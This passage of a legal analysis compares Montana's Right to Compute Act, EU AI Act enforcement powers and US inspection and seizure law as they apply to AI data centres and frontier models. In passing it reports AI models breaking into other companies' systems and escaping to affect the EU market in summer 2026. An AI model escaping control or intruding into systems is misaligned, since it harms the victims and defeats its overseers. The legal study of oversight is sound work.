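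Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), a compelling interest must be of the highest order, protect the public, and be one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Courts usually consider alternatives later, when they ask whether a law is narrowly tailored. Because Montana includes this requirement in the definition of a compelling interest, a judge there could not easily adopt the looser meaning that "narrowly tailored" has in intermediate scrutiny.

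The Act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data centre buildings

The list is open-ended, so preventing mass casualties would surely qualify. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, recognised only interests "in public health or safety". The Montana Legislature's amended *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) kept those words, but legislators dropped them before final passage. The deletion gives governments some extra room to justify restrictions. A city worried that data centres will raise household electricity bills does not have to present this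 as a health or safety problem, though it must still show an interest of the highest order. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) quotes the deleted words as if they were law.

It also credits Montana with requiring a shutdown mechanism, another provision that was in the original bill but not in the enacted law. The original bill would have required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law requires only that operators write a reasonable risk policy after deploying the system.

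### A report, an inspection and a seizure

If Montana required the example data centre, with its 30,000 chips, to report compute totals every quarter, the duty would probably fall outside the Act, because reporting doesn't restrict how a company uses its chips. If the state barred unregistered companies from computing, registration would be a condition of use and would have to pass the test. It probably would pass, since few measures are milder than filing a form. A fee is harder to classify, because the original bill listed fees among government actions and the final version does not.

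Right-to-compute laws apply less clearly to monthly inspections. The state could argue that a visit restricts the owner's privacy but not the use of the chips. That argument would fail if inspectors made the owner pause the machines, or if the owner had to agree to inspection in order to operate. The state would then have to show that no less restrictive method would work, which the Fourth Amendment does not require. In the example, the state would lose if provider logs and on-chip meters together caught as many unlicensed runs as inspection. Until tamper-proof meters exist, it would have a reasonable case.

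The Act, however, compares how much each method restricts *use*. A chip that stops at a preset number of operations restricts its owner's use far more than an inspection does, though a privacy lawyer might rank the same methods differently.

A seizure restricts both ownership and use. Montana would have to show that a lesser step, such as ordering the developer to stop the run, would not have worked. That would be difficult if officials took all 30,000 chips over one 39-day run, since the owner could rent them to someone else the next day. The owner would probably have to challenge the law that authorised the seizure, because the Act defines government actions as laws, policies and practices that a government entity has "enacted".

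### Can a state avoid the test by banning the activity?

The Act protects computing only when it has a lawful purpose. Suppose Montana banned unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations and a developer sued. The state could reply that unlicensed training is now illegal, so the developer has no lawful purpose and the Act does not apply. If that reply worked, an outright ban would not have to meet the Act's test, but a mild condition on permitted computing would.

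The text favours the developer. The definition of government actions includes "any law", a phrase that would have almost no effect if every new prohibition were automatically exempt from review. The Act also refers to lawful *purposes*. A run's purpose is whatever the model is for, such as designing medicines, and a limit on the run's size does not make designing medicines unlawful. The recitals in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also support this reading. They describe far-reaching restrictions on computing for lawful purposes as a problem, which makes sense only if a purpose can stay lawful while a government restricts the computing.

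A better reading is that a purpose is lawful if it would be lawful without the rule under challenge. The Act would still not protect fraud or computer break-ins, because other laws forbid them whatever tools the offender uses. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, take much the same position. They write that the right to compute is "not a right to break the law", but they would count it as an infringement if a state required a family to get approval to run a home server because it was too powerful.

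Under this reading, Montana could make it a crime to help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer who trained a model for that purpose could not rely on the Act. If the state instead banned every model *capable* of giving such help, it would have to justify the ban, because most of the developers affected would have innocent purposes. It would also have to justify a state copy of the federal superintelligence bill, which covers systems with listed traits regardless of what their developers intend.

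Governments could also argue that the Act covers only restrictions that independently infringe a fundamental right, because the main rule describes restrictions on computing with the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". But the Act's statement of findings applies the same test to "any restrictions", without that clause, so the legislature probably meant that restricting computing is itself the infringement.

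### Whom does the Act bind?

Montana's Act does not bind Congress or federal agencies. It defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and disclaims any effect on federal law. Montana could not have bound them, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, a data centre in Montana would have to comply despite its right to compute. Montana's Act would not have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive either.

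Cities, counties and state agencies must obey Montana's Right to Compute Act. Its definition of government actions also includes state laws, but the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can generally change it. If legislators passed an AI inspection law in 2027 and wrote that it applied despite the Act, the inspection law would prevail. If they did not mention the Act, a judge might try to apply both laws, and a company could then demand proof that the inspections were necessary. Montana's 2021 law protecting religious exercise with a least-restrictive-means test is also an ordinary statute.

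The findings make the more ambitious claim that the property and free expression clauses of Montana's constitution already include a right to own and use computers. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed, no ordinary statute could override that right. But courts decide what a constitution means, and legislative findings do not bind them.

The Act could change soon. The legislature meets in January 2027, and by November there were already about 50 requests to draft bills on data centres, according to Kidston in *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*.

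### The first lawsuit

CubCloud AI has 18 employees and runs an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial part of Missoula, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data centre to close what staff called a loophole. CubCloud complies with the new rules but says they prevent it from building a separate structure for more computers.

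The company sued on 4 November. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that represents it, says a blanket rule covering so small a firm cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, 2026). The city replies that the Act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please" (MTPR, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026).

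Montana's older law on cryptocurrency helps the city. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) expressly forbids local governments to keep mining businesses out of industrial zones, so legislators knew how to write a right to a location but did not include one in the Right to Compute Act. CubCloud can answer that the Act covers ordinances and treats nuisances from data centre buildings as a compelling interest, which would be pointless if the Act did not apply to rules about those buildings. CubCloud has the better argument on whether the Act applies. Whether the ordinance passes the Act's test depends on evidence, and the city has one fact in its favour. KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* reports that the city still allows some small-scale uses.

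The Act has influenced policy without a court ruling. In July 2026, Missoula County adopted a one-year emergency ban on new and expanded data centres outside the city. Its draft study then found that the Act probably does not allow a permanent ban (MTPR's *Missoula County releases draft study on data center impacts*, 2026). The county still expects to be able to regulate noise, water use, backup power and location. Residents who drafted their own zoning proposal called the Act their main roadblock and tried to comply by regulating only physical infrastructure and documented effects on neighbours (KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations*).

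### Other states

Arizona enacted a much narrower law in the same month as Montana. MultiState explains that the Arizona law only stops local governments from restricting an individual's computing at home.

New Hampshire came closest to copying Montana. Its House passed HB 1124 in March 2026 after a 15–0 committee vote, but the Senate sent the bill to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. Two months before passing the bill, the House had rejected a constitutional amendment providing that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The committee had voted 17–0 against the amendment, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). Unlike HB 1124, the amendment would have bound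 later legislatures.

Ohio's HB 392 is still in a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature, and will lapse at the end of December unless legislators pass it. South Carolina's H. 4657 had only been introduced when Barkley and Chinault surveyed the states in spring 2026. More bills are likely, because the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, is promoting a version of the Act. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) notes that the council also warns against broad licensing regimes in its guide.

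### Evidence first or precaution first?

Supporters object to how little American governments have to prove under rational-basis review. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* praises Montana for making its legislature "do its homework". The legislature can amend the Act, so this overstates how far the Act binds it, but the phrase fairly describes what cities and agencies must now do. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* similarly argues that the bill would keep government focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats".

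Taylor Barkley argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that states should punish harmful conduct rather than regulate general capability, because technical rules go out of date. He and Chinault also object to compute thresholds, saying that even one that covers only the largest developers makes it easier for a later government to set a lower one.

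Local officials in Montana argue the opposite from experience. Missoula County wrote its data centre rules in 2021, after trouble with a noisy cryptocurrency mine. In the Flathead Beacon's *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), Commissioner Josh Slotnick said that a data centre meant "something very different" then, and that the county needed time to consider the new effects. The county therefore imposed a temporary ban before studying them. Towe (2026), in *Montana needs a data center moratorium*, calls for a statewide pause, recalling that legislators considered a moratorium on coal mining in 1973, after a federal study proposed 21 coal-fired power plants that would have used half the water in the Yellowstone River. The Act has no exception for temporary measures, so a government that wants a pause while it gathers evidence must already have enough evidence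 to justify the pause.

These officials are worried about water and noise, but their argument is stronger for dangerous models. A city can order a noisy data centre to install quieter fans after the first complaints, but nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them. Barkley responds to people who call the law premature by arguing that waiting to understand computing fully before protecting it would mean years of uncertainty for innovators. That does not address the worry about an irreversible first accident, because laws against harmful conduct mostly apply after the harm.

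The Act leaves room for some precaution. A state could cite test results or near misses, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, without waiting for a catastrophe, and it could probably require the reports that would supply more evidence. It would struggle to justify a restriction if experts thought a danger was serious but could not test for it. The European legislature won in *Fedesa* on a scientific disagreement of that kind, but a Montana agency would probably lose.

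## How does European law limit the enforcement of the AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act already gives officials most of the powers that American bills only propose, including inspecting a company, examining model weights and taking a model off the market. Officials may use several of these powers only when necessary, but the Act states that condition most vaguely for the most drastic power, ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer challenging such an order would have to rely mainly on older cases about cartel inspections and confiscated goods, and European judges tend to defer to officials when scientists disagree.

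### The Act after July 2026

The 2024 AI Act regulates two main kinds of AI. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many tasks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the Act is not a licensing regime for models.

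National market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys and machinery, supervise most AI systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

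Two laws changed the enforcement rules shortly before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also gave the AI Office detailed powers of inspection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the European Commission examines models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

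| Power | Applies to | Condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training data | High-risk systems | Limited to what officials need for their tasks |
| Source code | High-risk systems | Necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| Entering premises | AI systems | A judge's authorisation where national law requires it |
| Information requests | General-purpose models | Necessary to assess compliance |
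| Evaluating a model | General-purpose models | Information insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Ordering safety measures | General-purpose models | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | General-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim ban | General-purpose models | Urgency, and an apparent infringement |

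### Source code as a last resort

The Act's clearest necessity test limits access to source code. Article 74 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 74*) gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developer used for training and testing. An authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

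Suppose a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men. If the authority reproduces the problem with the developer's test data, it can order a correction without the code. If the problem appears only in real use and the documents do not explain it, the request for code should succeed. American search law does not require authorities to try tests and documents before seeking code.

Article 74 does not mention model weights, although a trained system's behaviour depends more on its weights than on its code. The Commission's implementing regulation lists weights and source code separately, so weights are probably not source code. An authority might therefore argue that it can demand weights without meeting the two conditions for source code. The developer could answer that the Act's rules on certifying high-risk systems let outside assessors see a trained model's parameters only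 after other reasonable means have failed. It would be odd if market inspectors could get them more easily.

These conditions will matter little before December 2027, because officials may request code only to check requirements that do not yet apply.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on product checks, national authorities can also make unannounced inspections and enter any premises that a business uses for its trade. The regulation does not require officials to request documents first, but it does require them to use their powers proportionately. It lets each country decide whether they need a court's permission.

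### Inspections and the cartel cases

The AI Office alone supervises most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the new Article 75a, its officials may enter the provider's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the provider resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it.

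The judge has a narrow role, which is to check that the coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive", as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement and how serious it is, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU courts can review the decision to inspect. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the draft inspection powers to those in competition law. The judge's test comes almost word for word from competition law, so a company would rely on the case law on cartel inspections.

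In 1987 Commission officials tried to inspect Hoechst, a German chemicals company suspected of fixing plastics prices. Hoechst refused to let them in without a search warrant. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not extend to business premises. But it recognised a general principle of EU law that protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, and held that the Commission could not force its way in without following national procedures.

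In *Roquette Frères* (2002), a French judge had relied on the Commission's own account to authorise a visit to a French starch company suspected of fixing prices. The Court of Justice held that a national judge could require a detailed explanation of the suspicion but not the evidence behind it. The judge could refuse to authorise coercion if the suspected harm was so small, or the evidence sought so minor, that entry would be manifestly disproportionate.

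The Court of Justice has also limited what officials may look for during an inspection. In 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over its electricity prices for trains. The Commission had told its officials beforehand about a separate complaint against a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, which the Commission used to order two more inspections. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court annulled the decisions ordering those two inspections. Officials may act on evidence they come across by chance, but the Commission may not brief them to look for evidence on a subject outside the inspection order.

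The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give officials no power to enter buildings. They do have that power when inspecting a company over its chatbot, so they might be tempted to use such an inspection to look for evidence about the underlying model. Article 75a lets the AI Office use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so evidence found by chance could probably support a case about the model. If officials had gone in expecting to find it, the company could rely on *Deutsche Bahn* to challenge its use.

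### Business premises under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, protects business premises more than *Hoechst* did. In 1985 French inspectors investigating road-building contracts entered the offices of 56 companies at the same time, without a warrant, and took several thousand documents. The law let them decide how many visits to make and how long to stay. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the court held that a company's offices can count as its "home" and that France had violated the companies' rights. It accepted that the state may have more freedom to inspect offices than houses. Six months later, in *Roquette Frères*, the EU's Court of Justice told national judges to take this ruling into account.

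An inspection without a warrant can be lawful if a court can properly examine afterwards whether it was necessary. Delta Pekárny, a Czech bakery company, was fined for stopping competition officials from looking through some of its correspondence during an inspection in 2003. The officials had no judicial authorisation, and the Czech courts that reviewed the fine never examined whether the inspection had been necessary. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by four votes to three. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the Court of Justice held that its own system of review after inspections met the European Court of Human Rights' standard.

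Article 75a follows this compromise. In a country whose law requires no warrant, the AI Office can enter on its own decision, and the company can challenge that decision afterwards in the EU courts. American law, by contrast, normally requires precompliance review under *Patel*.

An American administrative warrant requires no suspicion, whereas the cartel cases assume that the Commission already suspects an infringement. Article 75a requires reasonable grounds for suspicion before the AI Office opens a formal investigation, but it lets the office use its inspection powers earlier. The AI Office could argue that it needs no suspicion to inspect, because product inspectors routinely make random checks. A company could reply that the judge's test, which covers the grounds for suspicion, would make no sense if officials needed none. The company's reading seems better where the AI Office wants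 to use force, but no court has ruled on the question.

### From a request to a withdrawal

To enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), it may ask for the technical documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Court of Justice has enforced such requirements. In 2016 it annulled a Commission information request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the questions were very numerous and the stated reasons were too vague to show what the Commission was looking for.

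The next step is to test the model, which the European Commission's *Article 92* allows on either of two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if it has first found the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, without first asking for information. It can therefore skip the information request for the most powerful models, which the Commission is most likely to examine.

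Under the implementing regulation, access can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to change its internal state during a test, up to all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Each decision must specify the means and conditions of access, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This test is looser than the one for a recruitment tool's source code because officials don't have to try an ordinary user's access before asking for weights. If a developer thinks evaluators only need to query the model, for example to find out whether it explains how to make a pathogen, it would have to rely on the EU's general principle of proportionality.

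According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request steps to comply with the AI Act, safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. Safety measures require an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is subject only to the general words "where necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would require more evidence for ordering an extra filter than for removing the whole model.

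A court would probably not accept that result, because proportionality binds the Commission whether or not an article mentions it, and "necessary" should mean that a filter would not have been enough. It would still be better for the Act to state this. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before issuing an order and make the developer's commitments binding, but it does not have to. This resembles the bargain that ended the June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic, except that the bargaining could take place before any order.

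These requests are compulsory in practice, because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the fine must be proportionate. The developer must also get at least 21 days and 50 pages to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, a much fuller review than it gives the request itself.

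### The first requests

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers, which is to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

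Mätzler reports that the documents were headed "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 has no voluntary version, so a model developer that took the heading to mean it need not answer could be fined.

The Commission's requests for safety information followed the break-ins of summer 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Commission would not name the recipients but was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office judged their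 voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). None of these reports mentions a formal evaluation, an order against a model or a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a possible defence, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not cover testing but become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, since a break-in harms its victim whether or not the model is on sale, but it is harder to support from the Act's text. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as planned trials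 of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. The companies' best reply would be that the legislature exempted testing and made no exception for accidents. The Commission's position would be stronger if the same model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe.

Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

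### Can the Commission impose an emergency ban?

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Act's articles on models do not contain this power. The Commission may use it only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission has made an initial finding that the developer infringed the Act. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures, whereas a provisional order under the American FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most.

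A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself this power. The Act lets the Commission adopt implementing rules on evaluations and on "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, but a ban is neither an arrangement for testing a model nor a safeguard for its developer. By contrast, the EU legislature wrote the Commission's interim powers over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders partly because they gave border guards powers over people that only the legislature could grant.

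The Commission has a good precedent in *Camera Care* (1980). A British camera shop had asked the Commission for urgent help against a manufacturer that refused to supply it. The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the power to end an infringement included a power to prevent serious harm in the meantime. The Commission could argue that its power to withdraw a model likewise includes a power to take interim measures. *Camera Care* covers only temporary and urgent measures, so a ban with no end date would be open to legal challenge even if this argument succeeded.

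The AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the product-checks regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). A company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an emergency, officials may act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. American courts reached much the same compromise in the poultry and mining cases.

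### Smuggled coins and a detained aircraft

The AI Act does not provide for the seizure of chips. The closest power is in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets authorities order a business to destroy a product or make it unusable. The AI Office now has that power over the AI systems it supervises, so it could in principle order a company to disable a chatbot permanently. The protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights would limit such an order, as it would limit any national law on seizing chips.

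The leading cases concern customs. In 1975 two men bought 1,500 gold coins from AGOSI, a German metals company, with a worthless cheque. British customs officers found the coins in a car at Dover and later refused to return them, although the company had done nothing wrong. In *AGOSI v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the state had struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. It found no violation, because customs could take the owner's care or fault into account and a court could review their refusal.

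In *Air Canada v United Kingdom* (1995), customs officers at Heathrow had found 331 kilograms of cannabis in a container on an airliner. They seized the aircraft, worth more than £60 million, and released it the same day for £50,000. The airline's staff were not suspected of smuggling, but customs had repeatedly warned the airline about poor security. The court upheld the seizure by five votes to four. The payment was less than a thousandth of the aircraft's value, so the measure was much easier to defend than keeping the plane would have been.

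Suppose the owner of the example data centre rented its 30,000 chips to a developer that used them illegally. Under the fair-balance test, the owner's conduct would matter a great deal. An owner that had ignored warnings about the customer would be in a position like Air Canada's, and a short seizure with a modest payment for release would probably be lawful. Keeping $900 million of chips from an owner that had checked its customer properly would be hard to justify. In *Bennis*, by contrast, the co-owner's innocence did not affect the outcome.

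### Pfizer and scientific doubt

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have established that the risk exists or how large it is. The EU treaties mention the principle for the environment, and the EU courts have extended it to health. The fullest account of the principle's limits is in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), decided by the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court.

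Farmers fed livestock the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Some governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned this use anyway. Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

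The court upheld the ban and set out what the principle requires:

- The risk must be more than hypothetical. Officials need some scientific evidence, though not proof.
- They must first obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow.
- They decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, but may not demand that a product carry no risk at all.
- They may depart from their own experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

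Pfizer also argued that the Council could have taken milder steps, such as waiting for more research. The court applied the lenient standard from *Fedesa* and rejected the argument.

Uncertainty weakens the necessity test because, if nobody knows how likely the harm is or how it would happen, nobody can show that a milder measure would be enough. In *Pfizer* this lack of evidence counted against the company, whereas in *Playboy*, the American case on scrambled television, it counted against the government.

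Applied to AI, the principle would help the Commission most when competent evaluators disagree. If some testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and others did not, the Commission could restrict the model without waiting for agreement, but it would still need the assessment. An order as unexplained as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would probably fail in the EU's courts, because the judges could not tell whether the danger was more than conjecture.

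Developers can also point out that *Pfizer* concerned a general rule for all users of an antibiotic, whereas an order to withdraw a model would concern one company. EU judges have examined individual withdrawals more closely. In *Artegodan* (2002), the same court annulled Commission decisions withdrawing several appetite suppressants, partly because no new scientific data had emerged to justify the change. A developer whose model had been on sale for a year could likewise argue that the Commission needed new evidence to withdraw it. After the summer of 2026, the Commission would have such evidence for models that had broken into other companies' systems, but its case against other models would be weaker.

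### The example data centre in both systems

Suppose the 30,000-chip data centre is in the EU, and its owner still rents the chips to a single developer. The AI Act regulates AI companies and contains little about companies that only rent out chips. The AI Office's detailed inspection power covers premises "of the operator concerned". An operator is a business such as a system's provider, importer or distributor, so the power probably does not cover the data centre's owner. The product-checks regulation refers more broadly to premises that a business uses, which would include a rented data hall. But according to a recital in the 2026 amendments, the AI Office should not use a general power to avoid the limits of a specific one.

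| Measure | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for compute totals | Congress could probably require regular reports without a warrant | Commission request to the developer, if necessary to assess compliance |
| Routine monthly visit | Administrative warrant, no suspicion needed | Doubtful without suspicion, and the building may be out of reach |
| Testing the weights | Warrant or order naming the tests | Commission decision naming the means of access |
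| Emergency order against the model | No general statute | Withdrawal power in the Act; interim ban open to challenge |
| Seizing all the chips | Limit on grossly disproportional forfeiture | No power in the AI Act; fair balance under national seizure laws |

Monthly visits would also be a poor way to enforce the European threshold. Running continuously, the chips would reach 10^25 operations in just under four days, so a monthly inspector would find such a run in progress only about one time in eight. Usage records would show the run for as long as the provider kept them, and officials can read them without entering the building. An EU court could therefore doubt both that the inspection suited its aim and that it was necessary. An American court would not ask whether it was necessary once officials had a warrant.

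The systems differ less once officials have ordered a model off the market. Challenging the order before the EU courts does not suspend it, and a judgment can take years. The developer can ask for an interim suspension, but it must show serious and irreparable harm, and the judges usually regard lost revenue as harm that money can repair later. A large developer would struggle to meet that test, while a small one might succeed by showing that it would go bankrupt before the judgment.

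## How are inspection and seizure limited for other dangerous products?

The United States has no law for inspecting AI developers, but its officials have inspected drug makers, gun dealers, nuclear plants and chemical factories for decades. They usually don't need to suspect a violation first. Congress or treaty negotiators wrote nearly all of the detailed rules on how often officials may inspect, what they may look at and what they may take. Courts have required a warrant, or a statute precise enough to replace one, but have hardly ever asked whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

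In the table, U.S.C. means the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, and CFR means the Code of Federal Regulations. The last two rows cover treaties under which international inspectors visit American sites.

| Regime | Who may enter | Routine visits | Warrant | What they may take | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (21 U.S.C. 374, 334) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No fixed number | None in the statute | Samples; goods, through a court | FDA for a short detention; a court, with a jury on request, for a seizure |
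| Gun dealers (18 U.S.C. 923) | ATF, the federal firearms bureau | Once in 12 months | Needed outside listed exceptions | Records that are evidence of a violation | For loss of a licence, a hearing and then a court |
| Nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.70; 42 U.S.C. 2236, 2138) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Inspectors stationed on site | None; access is a licence condition | Nuclear material, after revocation or in an emergency | The NRC, then an appeals court |
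| Toxic chemicals (22 U.S.C. 6723–6727) | International inspectors with federal escorts | Once a year at most sites | Administrative if the owner refuses; criminal after another country's accusation | Samples, for analysis inside the country | A judge, beforehand |
| Nuclear safeguards (22 U.S.C. 8121–8123) | International inspectors with federal escorts | No fixed number | Administrative if the owner refuses, except at very short notice | Environmental samples | A judge, beforehand |

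### Medicines

FDA officers can enter a drug factory, warehouse or laboratory without the firm's consent once they have shown their credentials and a written notice, according to FDA's *CPG Sec. 130.100 Inspectional Authority; Refusal to Permit Inspection*. This power comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374). Officers must inspect "at reasonable times and within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner", but Congress never defined "reasonable". The FDA reads its power as covering whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the inspection's objective, a test the agency applies to itself. Stevan Durovic, who promoted a supposed cancer drug called Krebiozen, argued that officials could not reasonably inspect outside normal business hours, but he lost, according to Open Casebook's *Durovic v. Palmer*.

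The strictest limits on an FDA inspection concern data. Inspectors may examine anything that bears on whether a medicine breaks the law, but not the firm's finances or prices, and only parts of its sales, personnel and research data. The FDA can also request records instead of visiting if it explains why. It does not have to request records before it inspects, whereas European officials must exhaust milder methods before they demand a high-risk AI system's source code. Congress exempted pharmacies and people who make drugs only for research or teaching from the fullest inspections, and an AI law could treat universities the same way.

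For medical devices, a manufacturer may choose a private inspector from a list that the FDA has approved. The inspector cannot have ties to the industry and must keep what it learns confidential, except from the FDA. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would work in much the same way.

Section 304 (21 U.S.C. § 334) limits seizure more tightly than section 704 limits entry. The government must sue the goods themselves in federal court, and either side can demand a jury. If the court condemns the goods, it can order them destroyed or sold, or let the owner post a bond and take them back to fix the problem under supervision. The government can normally bring only one case at a time over the same misleading label. That limit doesn't apply if officials have probable cause to think the product is dangerous or the label is fraudulent or seriously misleading. This exception allowed officials to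 make eleven seizures in *Ewing*.

Inspectors can also detain a suspect drug where they find it, with a senior official's approval, for up to 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs more time to go to court. The owner can appeal, and the agency must answer within five days. If it misses that deadline in a food case, the detention order ends automatically. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit, but an unanswered appeal counts as denied. The food rule is fairer because the company doesn't lose its appeal when the agency is late. Congress could also adapt the bond by letting a developer put a suspended model back into service once it has added a safeguard that officials can test.

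### Gun dealers

The gun-control law that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Biswell* let inspectors into a dealer's premises during business hours, with no limit on the number of visits. Congress added a limit in 1986. Under section 923(g) of title 18 in the U.S. Code, officers now need a warrant, and must show a magistrate reasonable cause to believe that the dealer has broken the law. They can skip the warrant for three purposes:

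- to check the dealer's record-keeping, but only once in any 12 months
- to examine records about a gun that investigators have traced to the dealer
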